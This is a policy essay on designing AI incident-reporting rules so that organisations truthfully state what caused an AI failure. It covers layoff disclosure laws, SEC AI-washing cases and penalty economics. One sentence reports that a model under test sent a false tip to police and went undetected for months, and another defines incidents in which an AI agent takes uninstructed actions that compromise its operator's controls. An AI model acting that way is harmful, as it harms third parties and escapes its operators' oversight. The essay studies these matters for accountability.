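# Designing AI incident reporting so that organisations state causes truthfully

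## What an incident report says about cause, and how it can be wrong

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or sometimes recording in an open database, that an AI system has failed or done harm. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had similar reporting systems for decades, and lawmakers have started to copy them. The European Union and California have both passed laws requiring AI incident reports. Lawmakers want the reports partly to learn from failures and partly to hold somebody responsible for them. The organisation that built or ran the system usually has to file the report, so it decides what to state as the cause, and it often has a financial stake in that decision.

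Most definitions of an AI incident build on the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse and uses the maker never intended. The OECD calls events that could plausibly have led to such harm "AI hazards", and includes near misses among them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that some definitions in current use include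 near misses and others exclude them.

The OECD definition of an AI incident is causal because it uses the words "leads to", so nobody can say whether an incident has happened without first taking a view on what the AI system did to bring it about. Guidance that three US federal agencies published in October 2026 defines a type of incident by its cause even more explicitly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an outside attacker directed do not count as the primary cause, so a developer who concludes that an attacker was behind an event must also conclude that it was not a control incident.

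In an incident report, an organisation tells an authority what happened, how bad it was and why. The reporter is the organisation legally required to file the report, and the attribution is its statement of how far an AI system caused or contributed to the event. Under-attribution means omitting or playing down AI's contribution. Over-attribution means blaming or crediting AI for something it did not cause, or caused only in small part.

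### One wrong ranking, three honest explanations

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. A woman arrives with unusual symptoms of a heart attack. The software ranks her low, a nurse accepts the ranking, and she waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage. The company that built the software is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer. The patient is the injured person and may sue either of them. A regulator wants to know whether other hospitals have the same problem, and an investor in the developer wants to know whether the product is still viable.

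A report on this event can be wrong about whether it happened, how bad it was, or what caused it. Outsiders can check whether it happened, because the patient knows she waited and her medical record shows the times. Severity takes more judgement because her recovery may take months, but an independent cardiologist can still measure the damage.

In this example, software ranked a patient too low, a nurse accepted the ranking, and the patient saw a doctor too late. An incident report could fairly give the cause as "software fault", because the ranking was wrong. "Human error" would also be fair, because the nurse had the training and authority to overrule the software, and the developer's manual says that rankings are only advice. So would "AI contributed". Examining the patient won't settle which cause to report, and neither will the usual test, which is whether the harm would have happened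 without it. The patient would have seen a doctor in time if the ranking had been correct or if the nurse had rejected it, and perhaps also if a staff shortage had not left the nurse forty seconds per patient. A reporter who names only one of these causes is choosing among several true answers.

A real form leaves a lot of room for that choice. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory, and one of the mandatory questions is how the AI system relates to the incident. The possible answers include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, and human error. The paper's example of overreliance, in which a physician accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnosis tool, is very close to the triage case. The triage case also fits "direct cause",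 which covers an erroneous output that is the primary reason for the incident, and "failure to act", because the software missed something it was there to catch. It arguably fits "human error" too, which includes inadequate monitoring by an operator. The framework classes overreliance and human error as indirect involvement of AI, and the other three as direct. Perset and colleagues say that the links can overlap, and they invite submitters to tick every one that applies. A developer could still tick only "human error", and that answer would more or less fit.

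The parties with something to lose hold the evidence that could narrow the choice, and the regulator starts with none of it. The developer knows which version of the software ran and how it handled the patient's data, and the hospital knows what the nurse saw on the screen. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, and that even the deployer may not have access to some of the context, such as what users typed in.

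The stated cause can also affect who pays. "Software fault" suggests that the developer is responsible, and "human error" suggests that the hospital is. But a hospital might still prefer to blame one nurse for one mistake, because blaming the software invites questions about every other patient it ranked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes the effect of such pressures in cyber insurance, where firms suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Wei and Heim cite research on an earlier form of this habit, in which firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Firms have reason to worry because, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor can use a candid report's account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time.

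### What the reporter stands to lose

Harm liability is what the hospital owes for the harm itself, in damages or fines. A reporting penalty is what it owes for failing to report, or for reporting late or falsely, even if a court later finds no fault in the care. The gap between the two matters more than the size of either. If an honest answer costs the hospital far more in harm liability than it risks in penalties for a false one, it has a financial incentive to distort its answer.

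A safe harbour narrows that gap. It is a rule that reduces or removes a sanction for those who meet stated conditions. For example, it might halve the fine for a hospital that reports within ten days and hands over its logs.

The term "materiality" comes from securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. It is also used more loosely for any threshold based on importance. A fault that injures one patient may be immaterial to the developer's shareholders, but it would probably be material if it occurred in forty hospitals.

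A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a second nurse spots the low ranking and moves the woman to the front of the queue, the software has still failed in the same way, but nobody owes damages and there is much less reason to hide the failure. Near misses are also far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

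### From event to record

Four things have to go right before the wrong ranking becomes a usable record. Somebody must notice the event, recognise that AI had a part in it, judge it reportable, and then attribute it truthfully. If each share counts only the events that survived the step before, the overall share is their product. With illustrative figures:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.168$$

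Of 1,000 events that AI helped to cause, people notice 600, connect 420 of those with AI, judge 210 reportable and state the cause of 168 truthfully. That is about 17%, although no single step loses more than half of the events that reach it.

**Noticing (0.6).** Automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hoefer reports that a model under test at the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect it until late September. Requirements to keep logs can help with this link, as can evidence from outside the reporting organisation, such as patients' complaints.

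**Recognising AI's part (0.7).** A hospital may report a patient's three-hour wait as a staffing problem and never check how its AI software ranked the patient. A fact trigger addresses this by requiring a report whenever the records show a certain fact, such as that the software was running when the patient arrived, regardless of what anyone thinks the cause was. A form that starts with such facts also helps.

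**Judging the event reportable (0.5).** This link depends on the reporting threshold (the level of harm or importance below which no report is due) and on the penalty for not reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, argues in an issue brief that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and minor anomalies, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage voluntary sharing. That concern is reasonable, but a threshold also gives organisations a way to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe research on US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

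**Attributing truthfully (0.8).** Penalties for false statements, protection for candid ones, the wording of the form and independent checks all affect whether a company states the cause truthfully. Companies do slant their answers when they can. Wei and Heim report that in US investigations of car defects, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the problems it had denied.

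Because the shares multiply, perfectly truthful attribution would raise the total only from 17 to 21 in 100, whereas reporting every event that staff had recognised would raise it to 34. The shares also affect one another. Suppose a rule punishes false attributions so heavily that the truthful share rises to 0.95, but hospitals respond by investigating less, so that recognition falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The stricter rule would then lower the total from 17 to about 14 in 100.

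A weak reporting chain also reduces a vendor's incentive to prevent harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of responsible AI, represents the whole chain with ρ, the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form the regulator can act on. In the model, a reporting duty adds μρ to the vendor's incentive to reduce harm, where μ is the scale of the enforcement it faces. If ρ were 0.17, the duty would add about a sixth of the incentive it would add if every reportable incident reached the regulator in usable form.

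Regulators cannot see these shares directly, only the reports. If reports double, that could mean twice as many failures, twice as many hospitals using the software, or that every hospital had stopped deciding its failures fell below the reporting threshold. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that raw counts from public databases mix the true rate of harm with the scale of deployment and people's tendency to notice and report it. They could calculate a collision rate for self-driving cars only because California requires companies to report collisions and also records the miles driven. The media-based database they used for comparison held 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also acknowledges that its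 incidents, which come from news stories, are probably only a subset of the total.

The product does not account for over-attribution, where a report blames AI for a delay it did not cause. If hospitals also blame the software for 32 such delays, the regulator will have 200 records that name AI, and 16% of them will be wrong. A mandate that only pressures reporters to name AI will raise that percentage.

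### The institution around the report

Who receives a report, and what they may do with it, affects what the reporter is willing to write. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and described the systems' design along seven dimensions. They built the framework to compare institutions, not to rate honesty, so the right-hand column is an inference from their material.

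| Dimension | Options | Bearing on truthful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures; accountability for harm | Strong: the prospect of fines deters candour |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Strong: other witnesses can contradict the reporter, and a receiver without power to punish earns more trust |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Weak |
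| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation (a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do harm); near miss; harm event | Moderate: a near miss brings little or no harm liability |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mixed: a mandate brings in reports without making them true |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Moderate: it protects staff from reprisal but hampers follow-up |
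| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Strong: audits expose false causes, while sanctions give a motive for them |

The policy goal is the most troublesome part of the framework. Wei and Heim found that systems which serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to call for opposite choices, and they suggest that policymakers may need separate systems. US aviation has a system built for learning, in which pilots and other staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A mandate that requires a company to tell its own regulator what caused an injury lacks that separation. The framework also leaves out operational details such as the wording of questions, although the triage hospital has to choose between "software fault" and "human error" when it answers one.

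## What companies attribute to AI when the audience changes

Before choosing penalties or wording, the designer of a reporting mandate has to predict which way organisations will slant the causes they report. Layoffs are a good test case because a company that cuts staff often has to explain the cut to a labour regulator, the press and its investors, who reward different answers. Nobody disputes that the jobs have gone, so any error is most likely to be in the stated cause.

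### New York's unticked box

American employers must give warning of mass layoffs under Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws. The federal law does not require them to give a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025). New York has its own, stricter law, and in January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state would use it to collect data on AI. The state originally planned to make employers disclose whether a layoff was related to their use of AI, according to Maurer's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* (2025), but the resulting form covers more than that.

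Employers in New York generally have to file notice 90 days before a layoff. Since March 2025 the online form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". Only employers who tick it go on to a second screen, where they specify whether AI or another technology was the reason, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* (2025). The state also publishes each filer's reason, so employees and journalists can read it. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), which copies the state's listings, shows that the law firm gave "Other" as its reason for closing two Manhattan sites with 888 workers. AI may have had nothing to do with those closures, but the entry shows how little an employer can disclose when it files.

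Nearly a year after the change, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None of the notices gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found the same in May 2026, and added that no filer had named any other kind of automation. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* points out that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked about adopting AI tools. On 3 December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported that no employer had cited AI, but its count covers only the first year, so an employer may have ticked the box since the spring.

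### What employers announce elsewhere

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they cite. Its figures differ sharply from New York's. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was less than 5% of 1,170,821 cuts, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). In May 2026, employers cited AI more than any other reason, for 38,579 of that month's 97,006 cuts (CME Group, 2026).

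If the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are 21% of the 2026 total, employers announced about 678,000 cuts in those eleven months, roughly 40% fewer than the year before. Cuts attributed to AI grew 2.6-fold while total cuts fell. Either AI began to displace far more people within a year, or companies became much more willing to cite it, and Challenger's count can't distinguish between the two.

The gap between Challenger's 142,393 and New York's zero is weak evidence that New York's employers are hiding something, because the two counts cover different periods and different kinds of layoffs. Most of the growth in Challenger's figure came in 2026, after the period that the 162 employers cover, so the 54,694 of 2025 is a fairer comparison. Challenger also counts jobs nationwide, including planned cuts, while New York counts notices from employers in one state, and only for layoffs above a certain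 size. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives the main tests for a mass layoff: at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site, or at least 250 in any case. A bank that cut 200 of the 5,000 people at its headquarters would meet neither test.

How surprising is the zero once we compare it with 2025? Suppose that each of the 162 employers had a 4.7% chance of naming AI, which is AI's share of Challenger's cuts that year. We would expect seven or eight ticks, and the chance of none would be tiny:

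$$(1-0.047)^{162} \approx 0.0004$$

But the 4.7% is a share of jobs, and a few very large announcements can account for most of those jobs. If only 1% of employers were inclined to name AI, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about 20%. So the aggregate figures alone cannot show that filers are holding back. Showing that requires examples of individual companies that gave different explanations to different audiences.

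Amazon is the most obvious example of a company that may have told different audiences different things about AI. The New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* quotes Amazon's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that generative AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon then left the box blank when reporting layoffs in New York. The two statements could both be true, because the first is a forecast about the whole company and the second is about particular layoffs at particular sites. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are even weaker cases, since a bank can adopt AI tools and lay people off for other reasons.

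The closest match predates the New York form. In early 2024 the delivery company UPS announced the largest layoffs in its history, and its chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make them possible. She gave the example of salespeople who could now prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2024) that AI was not replacing workers, and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs on the company's earnings call. For the same layoffs, UPS emphasised AI when executives discussed efficiency and denied that it was replacing workers when a journalist asked about jobs. This is only one case, and neither audience was a labour regulator.

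In more recent statements to investors, companies attribute job cuts to AI more bluntly. In June 2026 the software company Oracle disclosed in its annual securities filing that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and separately that its use of AI had led to workforce reductions. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Both examples come from National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). To learn whether the companies gave the regulator a different reason, someone would have to find and read New York notices for these same cuts.

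### Why the count might be zero

AI may have caused very few of these layoffs. The best evidence comes from the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, which surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey. More of them were using AI than a year earlier, but very few reported laying anyone off because of it. They were more likely to retrain staff, and some had scaled back hiring. Fear of publicity is a poor explanation for that result, because a firm has much less to fear from answering a central bank's survey than from filing a public notice. Similarly, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason in a June 2026 Gallup poll that National Law Review cites. These workers had no motive to protect their employers, although they may not have known how managers reached the decision.

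If this explanation is right, the announcements may be distorted, not the New York filings. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has made a similar argument about software engineers. He thinks companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, or exaggerating AI's part in them, and he cites the New York filings as evidence.

The question is also vague. National Law Review points out that the state never amended the WARN statute, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer at all. They may also wonder what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the sole reason or only a contributing one. Descriptions of the form differ on how closely technology must be linked to the layoffs. National Law Review says the form asks whether technology "contributed" to them, Gutstein and Uddin say it asks whether the job losses are "related to" technology, and TheWrap says it asks whether the layoffs are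 "due to" it. An employer could answer yes to one of these and no to another. The state's labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, acknowledged to Bloomberg Law before the launch that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge.

I doubt that vagueness alone explains the blanks. If the question confused employers, some should have ticked the box by mistake, just as others left it blank by mistake. The box covers automation in general, so a warehouse that installed robots or a shop that put in self-service tills could have ticked it without mentioning AI, but no employer did. A vague question makes it easier to leave the box blank, but an employer still needs some reason to prefer that.

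Ticking the box leads to a further question and puts a reason on the public record that may anger staff and attract journalists. Leaving it blank avoids both, and none of the accounts of the form mentions a penalty for wrongly doing so. Two employment attorneys did expect some deterrence. They told Bloomberg Law that New York's labour department often follows up with filers, sometimes audits them, and could presumably interview the affected employees. But an employer who has called a layoff "economic" has a reasonable defence, because economic pressure is often why companies buy the software. As in the triage case, several answers are true and whoever files the report can choose among them.

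I think the first explanation accounts for a good part of the zero in 2025, but will account for less of it if the zero persists. For someone designing a reporting form, it matters more that this one would probably have produced a zero either way. Employers would leave the box blank if AI caused hardly any layoffs, and most would also leave it blank if AI caused many but admitting it was unpleasant. New York has collected these responses for more than a year, but they are very weak evidence of which is true.

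### When the audience wants to hear about AI

Investors can give a company the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its use of AI, because they associate AI with growth and lower costs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought several cases against firms that did this.

The SEC brought the first two cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had advertised that it fed its clients' own data into machine-learning models to choose investments. According to the SEC, Delphia admitted to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had built no such algorithm, then kept making the claim publicly. Global Predictions, another adviser, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

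In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition. In April 2025 the agency charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. It alleged that contract workers completed them by hand.

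These cases concern products, and none of them is about layoffs. They don't show that Oracle or Block exaggerated anything. What they establish is that some companies will credit AI with work that people did when the listener is an investor, and Delphia is especially telling because it gave its regulator and its customers different accounts of the same algorithm. The temptation carries over to layoffs quite easily. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, will find it more comfortable to tell shareholders that AI has made the company more efficient. (Securities law also punishes companies for what they leave out, and a later section looks at how that risk changes the causes they state.)

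In the same week, a company can overstate AI's role in job cuts to investors and understate it to regulators. The count of AI-related cuts in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) could therefore be inflated by firms that want to sound modern, and also miss cases where software replaced people but the company gave another reason. The leading reason in November 2025 was "restructuring", which describes what a company did to its staff but not why. It accounted for 20,217 cuts, against 6,280 for AI.

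### The newer laws and bills

**California's SB 951** partly fixes this. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. It amends the state's WARN statute, so the duty is clearly compulsory. It defines AI, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It applies when AI or other automated technology, by replacing or automating jobs, caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the functions the technology will take over, and the type of system. The employer must also state at the top of the notice that it is for a technology displacement.

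The phrase "in substantial part" means that AI need not be the only cause, but it does not specify how much is substantial. An employer that decides AI's part was not substantial files an ordinary notice, and the text does not require it to state or explain that conclusion. The default is still to say nothing about AI, as it was in New York, and the heading makes an admission more conspicuous. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the penalty provisions have not changed. These allow up to $500 a day for failing to give the required notice, and SB 951 adds no separate penalty for a notice that misstates the cause. The start date of SB 951 is unclear. Giella gives July 2027, but the enacted text sets no date, and most California bills take effect on the 1 January after they are enacted.

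**Connecticut's Public Act 26-15** took effect in October 2026. According to Giella, it requires employers' WARN notices to address whether a workforce reduction is connected to AI deployment or other technological change. "Connected" is a looser link than California's "substantial part", and Giella reports no definition of the term and no penalty for a wrong answer. The law would improve on New York's box if the state requires every filer to answer yes or no, because an employer would then have to make a false statement to conceal AI's part. If the state accepts a blank, Connecticut will have much the same problem as New York.

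New York's AI Labor Information Act would use an annual report instead of a layoff notice. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) covers any business in the state that has more than fifty employees or is publicly traded. Each would estimate how many employees it had displaced or put on shorter hours "due in full or in part" to AI, how many it had hired or given more hours, and how many vacancies it had decided not to fill. Both houses passed the bill in June 2026. The governor had not signed it when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared in September, and has until the end of the year to decide.

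This design has several advantages over the box. Every covered business has to report, whether or not it has laid anyone off, so none can avoid the subject by leaving a box unchecked. The labour department would publish aggregate data, so a candid company would not be singled out. Asking about jobs gained as well as jobs lost also makes reporting feel less like admitting fault. But the bill doesn't define AI, and "in part" could cover almost anything. George Borrello, a state senator who voted against it, raised a fair example when he asked whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement, instead of hiring someone, would count (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026).

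Companies can be fined up to $500 a day for failing to report, with ninety days to put things right, but there is no penalty for a false estimate, so a company that writes "0" on time owes nothing. The state's main business lobby, the Business Council of New York State, objects in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* that separating AI from other causes is speculative, and that the bill punishes businesses for failing to report figures they cannot isolate. The first objection is serious, but the second gets the incentive wrong, because a business can avoid the fine with any estimate, even a careless one. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, makes a better case for concern, telling National Law Review that without a standard way of measuring AI's effects across firms, the totals could lead lawmakers to faulty conclusions.

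The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is still a bill, introduced by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley in 2025, with a House version following in June 2026. As Giella describes it, the Department of Labor would collect figures on AI-related layoffs from private companies and federal agencies and publish them in a report. Asking the question nationwide would at least remove the regional mismatch with Challenger's figures. But Giella's account mentions no test for "AI-related" and no penalty, and without them employers across the country could still report no AI-related layoffs.

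Lawmakers in both New York and California have also removed measures from their drafts that could have discouraged honest reporting. Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the New York bill, first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She told National Law Review that she dropped it because she had no clean answer about where the money would go. Earlier versions of California's SB 951, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) preserves, would have given displaced workers at larger employers a right of first bid on other jobs and some protection from dismissal during the notice period. There may be good reasons for such measures, but if the employer alone decides whether AI was the cause, a tax or obligation that depends on the cause penalises the employer for admitting it.

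Another New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, keeps charges of this kind by giving workers who lose their jobs to AI a ninety-day transition period with continued pay or retraining. The sponsors try to balance this with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, National Law Review reports. Whether the penalties are enough depends on how often the state could prove that an employer knew the true cause.

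### Predicting the direction of shading

A designer can make a rough prediction before drafting the form:

1. List everyone who will read the answer, including people who will see only a published version.
2. For each reader, write down what they can do to the reporter if it names AI, if it denies that AI was a cause, and if it leaves the answer blank.
3. Mark which answer each reader makes cheapest, and expect reporters to lean towards the answer favoured by whoever can hurt or help them most.

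Applying the procedure to New York's box gives roughly the following entries. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and nobody has measured them.

| Reader | If the employer names AI | If it leaves the box blank | Direction of shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour department | A further question, and perhaps a call | A small chance of an audit | Weakly towards under-attribution |
| Employees and unions | A grievance to organise around | Suspicion, if they have seen the software at work | Under-attribution |
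| Press and public | A story about replacing people with AI | Little to write about | Under-attribution |
| Investors | A hint of lower costs | No loss, since the company can tell them directly | Weakly towards over-attribution |

Three of the four readers give companies a reason to leave the AI box blank, and the fourth doesn't need the form. A designer who had filled in this table in January 2025 would have predicted that very few companies would tick the box, however AI was affecting jobs in New York.

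When two organisations report the same event, each needs its own table. In the triage case, the developer may lose customers if it reports a software fault, so it will tend to report "human error". The hospital may do the same if it fears questions about the software's other rankings more than a lawsuit over one nurse. The designer therefore cannot assume that the two reporters' errors will cancel out.

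## Setting the penalties for harm, silence and false statements

A legislature can offset a reporter's reasons for hiding AI's part in an event by penalising concealment. The size of the penalty needed depends on how much the reporter would lose by telling the truth and how often concealment is discovered.

Take the hospital whose triage software ranked a heart-attack patient too low, and suppose it knows the ranking was wrong. A truthful report costs it *r*, which covers the damages it will probably have to pay and whatever else follows from candour. If it stays silent or names a false cause, someone discovers the truth with probability *p*, and the hospital then owes the harm liability *h* plus a reporting penalty *m*. If nobody discovers the truth, it owes nothing. A hospital that cares only about expected cost will tell the truth when

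$$r \le p(h+m)$$

The legislature sets *m*, so it helps to rearrange the condition:

$$m \ge \frac{r}{p} - h$$

Suppose the hospital's liability is $10 million whether it reports honestly (*r*) or is found out (*h*), and that a lie is discovered one time in ten. With no reporting penalty, lying costs the hospital $1 million on average, while honesty costs it $10 million. To close that gap, the penalty has to be at least $10 million/0.1 − $10 million = $90 million.

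Whenever *r* equals *h*, the reporting penalty has to be more than the harm liability multiplied by the odds against discovery, which here are nine to one. If only one lie in a hundred came to light, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the harm liability. A legislature that raises damages to be tougher on AI injuries can therefore discourage honest reporting unless it also raises the reporting penalty. If it doubles the damages to $20 million and leaves the penalty at $90 million, lying costs $11 million on average and honesty costs $20 million. A hospital that was about to tell the truth would now save an average of $9 million by lying.

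Either of two changes would satisfy the condition with a smaller penalty. If legal protection for candid reports cuts *r* to $2 million, the penalty need only be 2/0.1 − 10 = $10 million. If better detection raises *p* to 0.5 and *r* stays at $10 million, the penalty is again 10/0.5 − 10 = $10 million. Although the penalty is the same, the incident costs the hospital a different amount in each case.

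| Design (harm liability $10m throughout) | Cost of honesty, *r* | Chance of discovery, *p* | Penalty needed, *m* | Average cost to the hospital, honest or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | $10m | 0.1 | $90m | $10m |
| Protection for candid reports | $2m | 0.1 | $10m | $2m |
| Better detection | $10m | 0.5 | $10m | $10m |

With protection, the hospital expects to lose $2 million from an event that did $10 million of harm, so it has much less reason to test the software before relying on it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue more generally that penalty discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase social harm, because they make misconduct more profitable. They focus on cases where deterrence is weak and misconduct pays, which describes a developer that knowingly skips safety tests better than a hospital with a faulty product.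 But a mandate will cover both and give them the same discount.

### Discounts that preserve deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how an authority can reward honesty without this loss. Suppose that violators face a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million sanction. The authority offers anyone who comes forward a certain sanction of slightly less than $10 million. Violators accept because this is slightly less than they expect to lose by staying silent. Somebody deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about $10 million, so deterrence hardly changes. The authority no longer has to find the people who report, and those people pay a known amount instead of running a small risk of a ruinous sanction. The "heavy penalty" row of the table applies this scheme to a hospital.

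The savings are probably smaller than they look. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare the authority to an army in peacetime, because even if everyone reports, it must keep enough inspectors to make its threat against the silent believable. In Malik's 1993 model, audits and punishments both use up resources, inspectors make mistakes, and pollution depends partly on chance. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, summarises the result as a reporting duty that lets the authority audit firms less often but obliges it to punish them more often. Whether society gains depends on the relative costs of audits and sanctions, and on how accurate the monitoring is. For AI incidents, this suggests that an authority needs staff to process admitted cases. If it hires only inspectors, the reports may go unprocessed.

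Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that reporting also brings repair forward, since a firm that has reported itself can start cleaning up at once, while an undetected firm has little reason to. Repair is also central to a surprising result in Livernois and McKenna's *Truth or Consequences?* (a 1996 working paper, published in a journal in 1999). They wanted to explain why so many firms obey pollution limits when the expected penalties are low. They find that, under plausible conditions, *lower* fines for breaking the limit produce more compliance, and the cheapest way to enforce a given level of total pollution is to set that fine at zero.

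Heyes explains the mechanism with the example of a machine that removes pollution and sometimes comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports the problem has to pay to plug the machine back in, while a firm that hides it can leave the machine off. If the fine for having an unplugged machine is heavy, firms hide the problem and the machines stay off.

Suppose the repair costs $2 million, the penalty for not reporting is $30 million, and inspectors catch one silent firm in ten, which must then pay for the repair as well. If the fine for the pollution is $1 million, reporting costs $3 million and hiding costs 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 30) = $3.3 million on average, so the firm reports. If the fine rises to $5 million, reporting costs $7 million and hiding costs only $3.7 million on average, so the firm stays silent and leaves the machine off.

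How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the harm is still going on. If the same triage software is running in forty hospitals, an early report could protect thousands of patients, and it may be worth forgiving a good deal to get it. If the harm was a single event that cannot recur, an early report has no continuing harm to stop. Even if the regulator sets the fine at zero, the patient can still claim damages.

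### Silence and false causes

So far the risk of discovery has been the same for silence and a false cause, but in practice it rarely will be. Inspectors can check the date and software version in a false report, but they have nothing to check when no report is filed. Suppose inspectors uncover 30% of false causes and 10% of unreported incidents, and *r* and *h* are still $10 million. A penalty of about $23 million is then enough to deter false causes, but deterring silence still takes $90 million. If the legislature sets both penalties at $23 million, the hospital's cheapest option is to file nothing.

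The New York bill on annual estimates of AI-related job losses has the opposite fault, because it penalises a missing report but not a false one. Under such a rule, the hospital would file promptly and name a false cause, which would cost it on average 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

Whether silence or a false statement needs the heavier penalty depends on what is being reported. With mass layoffs, the authority can usually see that a site has closed, so it will know if the employer failed to give notice. The employer's reason for the closure is far harder to disprove, so a false reason needs the heavier penalty. Silence needs the heavier penalty in the case of a software fault that only the developer's engineers have seen.

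### Comparing the maximum penalties

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers developers of the most advanced AI models. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to report an incident or makes certain false statements. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million (California Legislature bill analysis). The law places lighter duties on developers with annual revenue below $500 million (California Assembly committee analysis), so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

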